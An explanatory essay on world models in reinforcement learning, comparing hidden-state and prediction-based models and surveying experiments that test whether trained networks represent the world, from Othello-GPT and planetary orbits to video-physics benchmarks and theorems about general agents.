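Engineers face the same choice in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. To plan, the agent needs a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. A hidden-state model assigns probabilities to the states of a world that produces the observations, as in de Blanc's corridor. An observation-based model keeps only predictions of what the agent will observe.

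### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard hidden-state model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of:

- a set of n hidden states, with a starting probability for each
- a set of actions and a set of observations
- for each action a, a table Tᵃ of the probabilities of moving from one state to another
- for each action a and observation o, a table Oᵃᵒ of the probability of that observation in each state

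In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the transition table contains the laws of a small world, and the observation table relates that world's hidden states to what the agent observes. A POMDP is still not a full physicalist hypothesis, because the agent's actions come from outside the model, as they do in AIXI.

The belief state b is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the history. After each action and observation, the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

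new b = b Tᵃ Oᵃᵒ / (the sum of the entries of b Tᵃ Oᵃᵒ)

In *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, Jaeger (2000) works through a small example with two states and no actions. At each step the system outputs *a* or *b*, then changes state.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of printing b | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Next state | 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 3/4 | Always 1 |

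Suppose the system prints b. Multiplying each state's starting probability by the probability of b in that state gives 1/3 for state 1 and 4/15 for state 2. Dividing each by their sum, 3/5, gives 5/9 and 4/9. After the transition, the probability of state 1 is 5/9 × 1/4 + 4/9 = 7/12, and that of state 2 is 5/12. The probability that the next symbol is b has risen from 3/5 to 5/8.

### Replacing hidden states with predictions

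*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed a model without hidden states. In this model, a test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press red, see 1, press green, see 1". The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a list of predictions for a few core tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for any other test.

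Jaeger's two-state system can be rewritten in this form. Let q be the current probability of b, which equals 0.8 − 0.3 × (the probability of state 1). Anyone who knows q can therefore work out the belief state, and substituting this into the update gives two rules:

After b: new q = 0.125 + 0.3/q

After a: new q = (0.8 − 0.875q)/(1 − q)

If q is 0.6 and the system prints b, the first rule gives 0.625, or 5/8, as before. The two rules always give the same predictions as the hidden-state model, without using any states.

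Littman and colleagues illustrate the role of memory with an agent that moves along a row of five cells. A "float" moves it one cell left or right at random, and a "reset" takes it to the right-hand end. The agent sees 1 only if it resets when it is already there. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to show 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and approaches 0.2 as the floats continue. A model that uses only the last ten steps can't get this exactly right, because the probability depends on the number of floats since the last reset.

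A linear PSR, in which every prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the core predictions, needs five tests here. The weights can be negative. For example, let pₖ be the probability of seeing 1 if the agent floats k more times and then resets. Then

p₄ = 0.0625 + 0.75 × p₂ − 0.0625 × p₀

Just after a reset, this gives 0.0625 + 0.375 − 0.0625 = 0.375, which is correct.

Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR never needs more core tests than the number of states in the smallest POMDP that makes the same predictions. If that POMDP has n hidden states, each test has a list of n success probabilities, one for each state. The prediction for the test is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the belief state. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. So we can choose n or fewer core tests and calculate the prediction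 for any other test as a weighted sum of theirs, using the same weights after every history.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) derives the exact number of core tests a linear PSR needs from an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. That number is the table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. For the two lamps, every row is the same, because no history changes what the sensor will read after each action. The rank is therefore 1, and one prediction is enough, such as "press red, see 1". A hidden-state model that tracks both which world the agent is in and whether lamp B is on needs four states, but the smallest POMDP with the right predictions has only one state and doesn't represent lamp B.

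### The probability clock

Some systems have a small PSR but no finite hidden-state model. Jaeger's example is the "probability clock", which prints a's and b's. Its state is a list of three numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. Each a rotates the point by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) around an axis, and each b returns it to the start. The probability of another a depends on how many have appeared since the last b:

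| a's in a row so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another a | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

During a long run of a's, the probability rises and falls about once every six steps. The pattern never repeats exactly, because no number of 1-radian rotations adds up to a whole number of turns.

In a model with n hidden states, every belief is a weighted average of the n beliefs that are certain of one state, so the possible beliefs form a region with at most n corners. Each observation of a would have to map this region into itself. A rotation doesn't shrink the region, so it would have to move each corner onto another corner, and enough repetitions would bring every corner back to its starting point. Repeated rotations of 1 radian never do this, so no finite number of hidden states is enough.

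If the angle were a hundredth of a turn, a hidden-state model would exist but would need at least 100 states, while a PSR would still need only three predictions. Singh and colleagues explain that PSRs are more general because their weights can be negative, unlike a POMDP's probabilities. *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) corrects a mistake in his general recipe, which gave negative "probabilities" for some angles. The mistake did not affect the 1-radian clock, and changing the starting point makes the recipe work for every angle.

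The clock is a good argument against requiring a finite list of hidden states, but not against physicalist hypotheses. A world with a counter that counts the a's since the last b gives the same probabilities as the clock. This world has infinitely many states, because the count has no upper limit, but a short program can describe it.

### Knowledge that an agent can check

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has long argued that an agent's knowledge should consist of predictions. Sutton (2000) proposed that most knowledge consists of predictions that depend on a starting state, a way of behaving and an event that ends the prediction period. For example, an agent might predict that if it goes to the street corner, a bus will come within an hour. It can check this by going there and waiting, without anyone having to interpret the claim.

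*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) turned this into the principle that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can itself verify that knowledge. A database may contain the statement "Birds have wings" but have no way to check it. People must then find its mistakes, so the database can't grow beyond what they can monitor.

This resembles the phenomenalists' project and runs into a similar difficulty. Sutton (2001) gave the example of a book lying on a table. A few words are enough to state that the book is there, but a full account of how to check the statement would be far longer, and even one piece of it, such as how the book would look and feel to someone who picked it up, is hard to spell out. According to *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019), research in this tradition describes even abstract concepts entirely in terms of sensation, behaviour and time.

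Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the most capable AI agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations rather than from human writing. A health assistant, for example, might use a world model to predict how recommending a gym would change a user's heart rate, and correct the model whenever a prediction fails. They argue that an agent that only imitates human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. An agent trained by imitation 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and would have needed experiments to get any further.

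In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models lack this kind of ground truth because they don't predict how a person will respond to them. Patel objected that you can ask a model what the user will say next. The answer would be a prediction, but the model can learn from it only if something compares it with what the user actually says.

Sutton's principle identifies a real weakness in the physicalist agent's belief about lamp B, because no experience can correct that belief. But an agent can have tested evidence about things it can't see, as with Yudkowsky's spaceship. If the red button lit the second lamp in a hundred similar rooms with windows, the agent would have good reason to expect the same behind the wall. A strict version of the principle would rule out this conclusion.

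The rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend, such as heart rate, exam results and carbon dioxide levels, are also measurements. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust the reward when it leads to unwanted behaviour. This helps with problems that users notice, but a user with a healthy heart rate and an undetected tumour would not report a problem.

### Training a model to predict observations

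Most current world models are neural networks, which learn their own internal states. What these states contain depends partly on what the training loss compares. The Dreamer agents learn to predict observations. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which has two main parts. The first compresses each video frame into a code, then reconstructs the frame from it. Its loss is

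squared pixel error + 0.2 × LPIPS error

LPIPS measures how different two images look. The second part predicts the code of the next frame from earlier codes and actions. During training, it receives codes mixed with noise and minimizes the squared distance between its prediction and the clean code. An extra loss term trains it to produce a frame in a few steps. The agent then practises inside the finished model.

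Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play from the video game Minecraft. It was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself, and it did so in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long games. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. People also tried to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside Dreamer 4's world model. They succeeded at 14, compared with five in the best earlier model.

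The model's typical failure is inconsistency beyond its 9.6-second context. Items in the player's inventory sometimes become unclear or turn into other items, whereas in the real game an item stays the same until something happens to it. The loss doesn't enforce this directly, and drawing the wrong item may increase the loss very little because an icon 16 pixels square covers only about 0.1 per cent of a 640 by 360 frame. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis showing that training by reconstruction can produce features that are uninformative for perception.

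### Training a model to predict reward and value

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't have to predict observations at all. It converts recent observations into a latent state, then imagines a series of actions. After each one it predicts the reward, the value (the expected total of later rewards) and the policy (the probability of choosing each next action). Its loss is

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over the imagined steps

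*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains value equivalence, the theory behind this approach. The designer chooses a set of policies and a set of value functions, and a model is good enough if it gives the same expected values as the real environment for all of them. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one remains. With small sets, a simple model can be right about value even if it is wrong about most observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone network, where a model that predicts delays and energy use can be more useful than one that predicts users' exact coordinates.

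However, the model may be unreliable for policies very different from the one that produced its training data. It can also omit anything that has not affected reward so far. If a robot's owner later wanted it to fetch a blue cup, a model that represented all cups the same way might not help.

Minimizing MuZero's loss can also give values that differ from those the model implies. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that this can happen even if the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. The proof uses a loss that adds the covariance of the estimated and correct values to the squared error. Suppose two equally likely states have correct values of 0 and 10. The correct estimates have a loss of 25, while estimates of 2.5 and 7.5 have a loss of 18.75. Training with this loss would therefore pull the estimates towards their average.

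### Training a model to predict its own latent state

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the code of the next observation without reconstructing the observation. An encoder E turns an observation o into a code, and a predictor P uses the code and the action a to predict the code of the next observation, o′. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a loss of this form:

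average of ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

With the first term alone, the encoder could make every prediction correct by giving every image the same code, a failure called collapse. The second term, R, prevents this by penalizing codes that don't spread out, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) describes a version in which the codes must form a round Gaussian cloud, which is checked during training along randomly chosen directions.

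Predicting codes makes planning much faster. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a 15-million-parameter JEPA that learns from raw pixels and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that generates pixels.

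But preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the codes distinguish the states that matter. A JEPA planner usually looks for actions whose predicted code is close to the code of the goal. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested three ways of preventing collapse, including LeWorldModel's, and found that all three mixed the codes of tipped cups with those of upright ones. A planner could then get close to the code for an upright cup while the cup lay on its side. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) identifies a related problem. Most existing remedies control overall statistics of the codes, such as their variance, so a model can satisfy them and still lose information about how actions cause changes.

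*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* proposes a loss that requires the model to pick the true future state from several candidates. With eight candidates, a collapsed encoder gives each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. An encoder that can tell them apart has a loss close to zero, so this method needs no separate penalty against collapse.

### A latent state may be only a summary of the history

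A recurrent network, a common type of world model, updates its latent state q with a rule of the form

new q = f(q, action, observation)

*Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (2018) compares this with a PSR, whose state has a definite meaning as a set of predictions about observations. In both cases, the state summarizes the history. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a PSR gives two histories the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions for the core tests. Those histories may still have left the world in quite different conditions.

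A belief state is also calculated from the history, but a designer who builds a POMDP by hand decides what its hidden states represent. If one of them is "lamp B is on", the belief state gives the probability that lamp B is on. A model that learns states from observations has no such labels. Jaeger proved that when two models of the smallest possible size make the same predictions, an invertible linear map turns the states of one into those of the other. A number that seems to represent temperature in one model may therefore be spread across several numbers in another model that predicts equally well.

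The two lamps are a more extreme case. Suppose an engineer trains identical networks in world 1 and world 2, with the same random starting weights and sequence of actions. Both networks receive the same data, so they end up with the same weights and latent states, and neither can indicate which button lights lamp B.

There is more reason to expect latent states to match the world when observations are richer, because objects are often the most useful things to track. Hafner and colleagues found that an agent learned to copy human players better from Dreamer 4's representations than from those of Gemma 3, a language and vision model with far more pretraining data. They conclude that predicting video teaches a model something about the world that helps it make decisions. This is good evidence that the representations are useful, but showing that one of them represents a diamond requires separate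 tests.

### Rewards the agent doesn't see

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent sees every reward. A monitored Markov decision process drops this assumption. The agent sees the state of its environment, but a second system, the monitor, determines whether it also sees the reward. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer receives any feedback, but its task hasn't changed. Its goal is still to maximize

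Σ γᵗ × (environment reward + monitor reward), summed over steps t

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment reward counts whether or not the agent sees it, so good performance no longer depends only on the history. The monitor's own reward, which the agent always sees, may be negative if monitoring has a cost. The monitor can hide an environment reward but can't report a false one.

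The usual exploration methods can fail here. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin or a large one, but it observes their value only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring. Many algorithms encourage exploration by assuming that anything unfamiliar is valuable. An agent using this approach treats both coins as equally valuable, so it always takes the small one, which is closer. It never presses the button, so it never learns that the large coin is worth more.

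Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Kazemipour and colleagues call such a problem unsolvable, and aim instead for the best policy if every reward that can never be seen has its lowest possible value. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and the monitor, and alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. In an "optimize" episode, the agent adds a bonus to rewards it has seen only a few times, but assumes the worst about those it has never seen.
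2. In an "observe" episode, it tries to see rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts at one of them, it assumes that the chance of success could still be as high as 1 − e^(−c/n), where c is a constant that the designer chooses.

If c is 3, this upper limit is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually stops pursuing rewards it can't see. Observe episodes also become rarer as training goes on.

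Kazemipour and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy falls noticeably short of this target. The limit is inversely proportional to the lowest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times higher if a monitor works 5 per cent of the time than if it always works. In their tests on 48 small benchmark tasks, the algorithm did better than the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

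One experiment shows why the pessimism is useful. In a grid containing a treasure chest, some cells give a reward of −10 that the agent can never observe. The older algorithm started with random estimates of these rewards. No observation could correct them, so it kept visiting the cells. The new algorithm learned to avoid them and go to the treasure, even when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time. Giving it a model of the monitor in advance reduced the number of steps it needed by 30 per cent on average.

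The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, which is impractical when there are too many states to list. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) studies agents that estimate rewards by generalizing from what they have seen. This can help if hidden rewards follow the same pattern as visible ones. But when no reward is ever visible, there is nothing to generalize from, and the paper calls such problems "hopeless".

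The two lamps become a hopeless problem if lighting lamp B gives a reward of 1 that the agent never sees. Kazemipour and colleagues' worst-case rule would assign 0 to both buttons, leaving the agent indifferent between them. This is too pessimistic because the hidden rewards are connected: one of the buttons must light the lamp, but the rule sets each reward to its minimum separately. An agent whose hypotheses include worlds 1 and 2 can account for this connection and press red, as before. If it doesn't trust its prior, it can toss a fair coin to choose a button, which gives it an even chance of lighting the lamp in either world.

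## Testing whether a trained predictor has learned a model of the world

A large network that learns to predict text, game moves or video frames has a phenomenalist training objective, because the loss scores only its predictions of data. The network may still come to represent whatever produces the data, because that can be an efficient way to predict them. Researchers have looked for such representations by examining networks' internal states, retraining networks on new tasks, comparing generated videos with real experiments, and proving theorems about capable agents.

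Interpreting the results requires distinguishing whether a network predicts correctly, whether it represents the state of the world, and whether it uses that representation. For example, a network might read a list of moves along a row of five cells, such as "right, right, stay, left", and predict which moves are possible next. Correct predictions don't prove that any number inside the network rises and falls with the position. Even if one does, the network may not use it when retrained to answer a new question, such as whether the current cell is even-numbered.

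### Reading an Othello board from a network

The best-known early test used the board game Othello, in which each move places a disc on an 8 by 8 board and turns over any opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network. It was trained only on lists of moves, such as A4, without the rules or a picture of the board. The moves in the training games were random but legal, so the network learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

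A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about the world from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to find the board state in Othello-GPT's activations. Editing the activations to represent a different board changed the predicted moves to suit that board. The edit is better evidence than the probe alone, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test on seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled boards to find the match.

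These experiments are good evidence that a network trained only on moves can track the board. But they tested the board's role only in predicting Othello moves. Othello is also a special case because the list of moves determines the board exactly.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

When the data leave the hidden state uncertain, the best predictor needs a belief state, a list of the probabilities of each possible hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues argued in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, should represent this list even if they are trained only to predict the next symbol.

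One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the process started sees just two symbols:

| Symbols seen | What comes next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random bit | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/4 |

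Both observers make the same prediction for the next symbol. A network that kept only this prediction would lose information it needs one step later, so training should favour keeping the beliefs themselves.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from 64 activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal. When the researchers fitted the map to only 20 per cent of the inputs, it still worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

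A second process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The belief states could be read only from all the layers together.

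Researchers later found the same geometry in recurrent networks. A hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the beliefs are absent.

The processes in these experiments had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses its current beliefs to calculate its next ones. A more basic limit is that infinitely many hidden-state models can produce the same stream, and the theory predicts that a network will represent the smallest. For the two lamps, the smallest is the one-state model without lamp B, so a network could pass this test perfectly without representing lamp B at all.

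### Retraining on new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested directly whether a network uses a model of the world. They retrained the network on many small datasets whose answers depended only on the state of the world, then examined how it extrapolated. A network that uses such a model should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and often different answers for histories that lead to different states.

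A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped. When the researchers retrained a network to output the board, its mistaken boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

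This is consistent with the probing results, because a network can contain a board state that probes can read and still group positions by their legal moves when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues add that probes can't show which of several readable variables a network is using. Probe results for Othello also depend on whether one describes the discs by color or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

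Their main experiment replaced Othello with planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, from the rule that they are ellipses, but it took Isaac Newton's law of gravitation to explain them and to solve other problems. By that law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

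m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers retrained the network to predict this force, giving it 1 per cent of the true values for our solar system, and its predictions were poor. They then retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

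The larger test was partly unfair, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a sun. An orbit therefore contains very little information about the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have computed from the positions.

### Three training choices that change the result

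Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to Vafa and colleagues' training setup. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Each bin started with its own random code, so the codes initially held no information about which bins were close together in space. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear probe for a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. A network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance without an accurate map of space.

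Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, the network predicted orbits more accurately than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

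It still didn't represent forces precisely until they also limited how many past positions it could use. In Newton's theory, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one if they are close together in time, because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the location determines the sun's pull. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of variable from the network.

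| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. Its predictions were better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who chose between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have rejected the one that represented forces best.

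Both networks represented something real, since a planet's orbit does have a shape, but the force is more useful if the situation changes. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, its path would no longer be an ellipse, but the law of gravitation would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to perform better in such cases. Their probes show that the force can be read from the network, but not that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues required.

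### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

Video models learn from far richer data than lists of positions. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026) introduced Physics-IQ, a standard test of their understanding of physics. The test uses 66 real experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, filmed from three angles. The model receives a text description and the opening of a scene, as a single image or a short clip, and generates the next five seconds.

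Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, corrected the test. They found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos, and movements unrelated to the experiment in 59. Their version compares the generated video with the real one on four measures. Three measure how far the movement in the two videos overlaps: where it happens, where and when, and where and how much. The fourth is the squared difference between pixels. Each experiment was filmed twice, and the two takes set the standard:

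score = ¼ × [min(1, E₂/E₁) + Σ min(1, V/R)], summed over the three overlap measures

V is the overlap between the generated and real videos, and R is the overlap between the two real takes. E₁ and E₂ are the corresponding pixel errors. Suppose a generated video has half the overlap of the real takes on all three measures and four times their pixel error. Its score is ¼ × (3 × 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.44, or about 44 on a scale of 100.

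The best current models score about that when they start from one image. The figures below come from *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), which combines its own runs with scores published by September 2026.

| Model | Starting from one image | Starting from a clip |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a "physical registry", best of ten chosen automatically | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano with a physical registry | 43.6 | 49.5 |
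| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – |

A low score can have causes other than bad physics. With the original descriptions, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions raised the later score to 26.5, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. Rädsch and colleagues also concede that the test can penalize a video that shows a different but physically possible outcome, and that it doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved.

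Tests that rate a video without comparing it to a recording can give a very different impression, because a video can break few obvious rules and still fail to match what happened. On WorldModelBench, for example, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 4.5 out of 5 for adherence to physics.

Neither kind of score measures what a model represents internally. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed video models on real footage and found a clear signal of whether a scene was physically plausible, even in models whose own videos broke the same physical laws. These models therefore contain information that they don't fully use when they generate a video.

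### Giving a video model a separate place for its forecast

The physical registry in the table is meant to close this gap. A separate, frozen JEPA-type network, which predicts codes instead of pixels, forecasts how the scene will develop. The video model stores this forecast in dedicated slots and updates them while it generates the video. During training, an extra loss compares the slots with codes of what really happened.

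In a controlled comparison, researchers trained versions of one model on the central camera's videos and tested them on the side views of the same experiments. Ordinary training gave a score of 41.3 from a single image. Adding the slots without the extra loss gave 45.0, and the full method gave 51.2. The separate slots mattered, because applying a similar loss to the model's ordinary video representations gave only 41.8.

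Interventions also suggest that the model uses the slots. Blanking the forecast cut one model's score from 36.0 to 16.8, though part of the fall may have come from giving the network an input unlike any in its training. Blanking it lowered a second model's score by less than three points. A more specific test replaced the forecast with codes from another video but kept the first image, the text and the random starting noise the same. The motion in the generated video became more like the motion in the other video, which is hard to explain if the model does not use the slots' contents.

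But the slots hold codes for future video, so this is evidence about what a camera will record. Other tests are more directly about unseen objects. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* includes IntPhys 2, in which a model must tell possible scenes from impossible ones. One of the four principles it tests is permanence, which means that objects don't simply vanish. A model might pass by learning that objects that go behind a screen usually come out again, but that is a regularity in the video itself, whereas lamp B never comes into view.

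### What a capable agent must have learned

Instead of testing particular networks, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about every agent that can achieve enough different goals. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of moving between states depend only on the current state and action, and don't change over time.
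- The agent observes the complete state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

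If p is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent would, the limit rises to 0.1. Making n a hundred times larger reduces either limit to about a tenth of its value, so even an unreliable agent must contain accurate information if it can pursue very long goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot's motor sometimes slips. The robot can turn left and try to achieve at most k successful moves in 100 attempts, or turn right and try to achieve more than k. A capable robot picks the likelier outcome. If it starts to prefer turning left when k reaches about 30, the motor works about 30 per cent of the time.

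The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave perfectly without containing any of this information. They tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the estimates were still accurate on average.

This conclusion is stronger than good prediction alone allows, because it is based on success at many tasks. But it shows only that an observer can extract a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say that the agent need not use such a model to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover hidden states, since the agent observes everything.

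*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that act at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below 1/2. The extension covers hidden states only if the goals refer to them, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can perform perfectly without containing a model of the hidden world.

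In the two-lamp example, the extended theorem assumes that the agent meets a standard of success in both worlds, which is what a designer would most like to prove. The agent might have to choose between two goals: press nothing and then have the red button light lamp B, or press green and then have the red button leave it dark. The right choice is to press nothing in world 1 and to press green in world 2. The agent gets the same sensor readings in both worlds, so it makes the same choice in both, or chooses at random with the same probabilities, and can't meet the theorem's standard in both. A trainer who could see lamp B could reward the right choice, but the agent would then be learning about the lamp from the rewards and not from its sensor.
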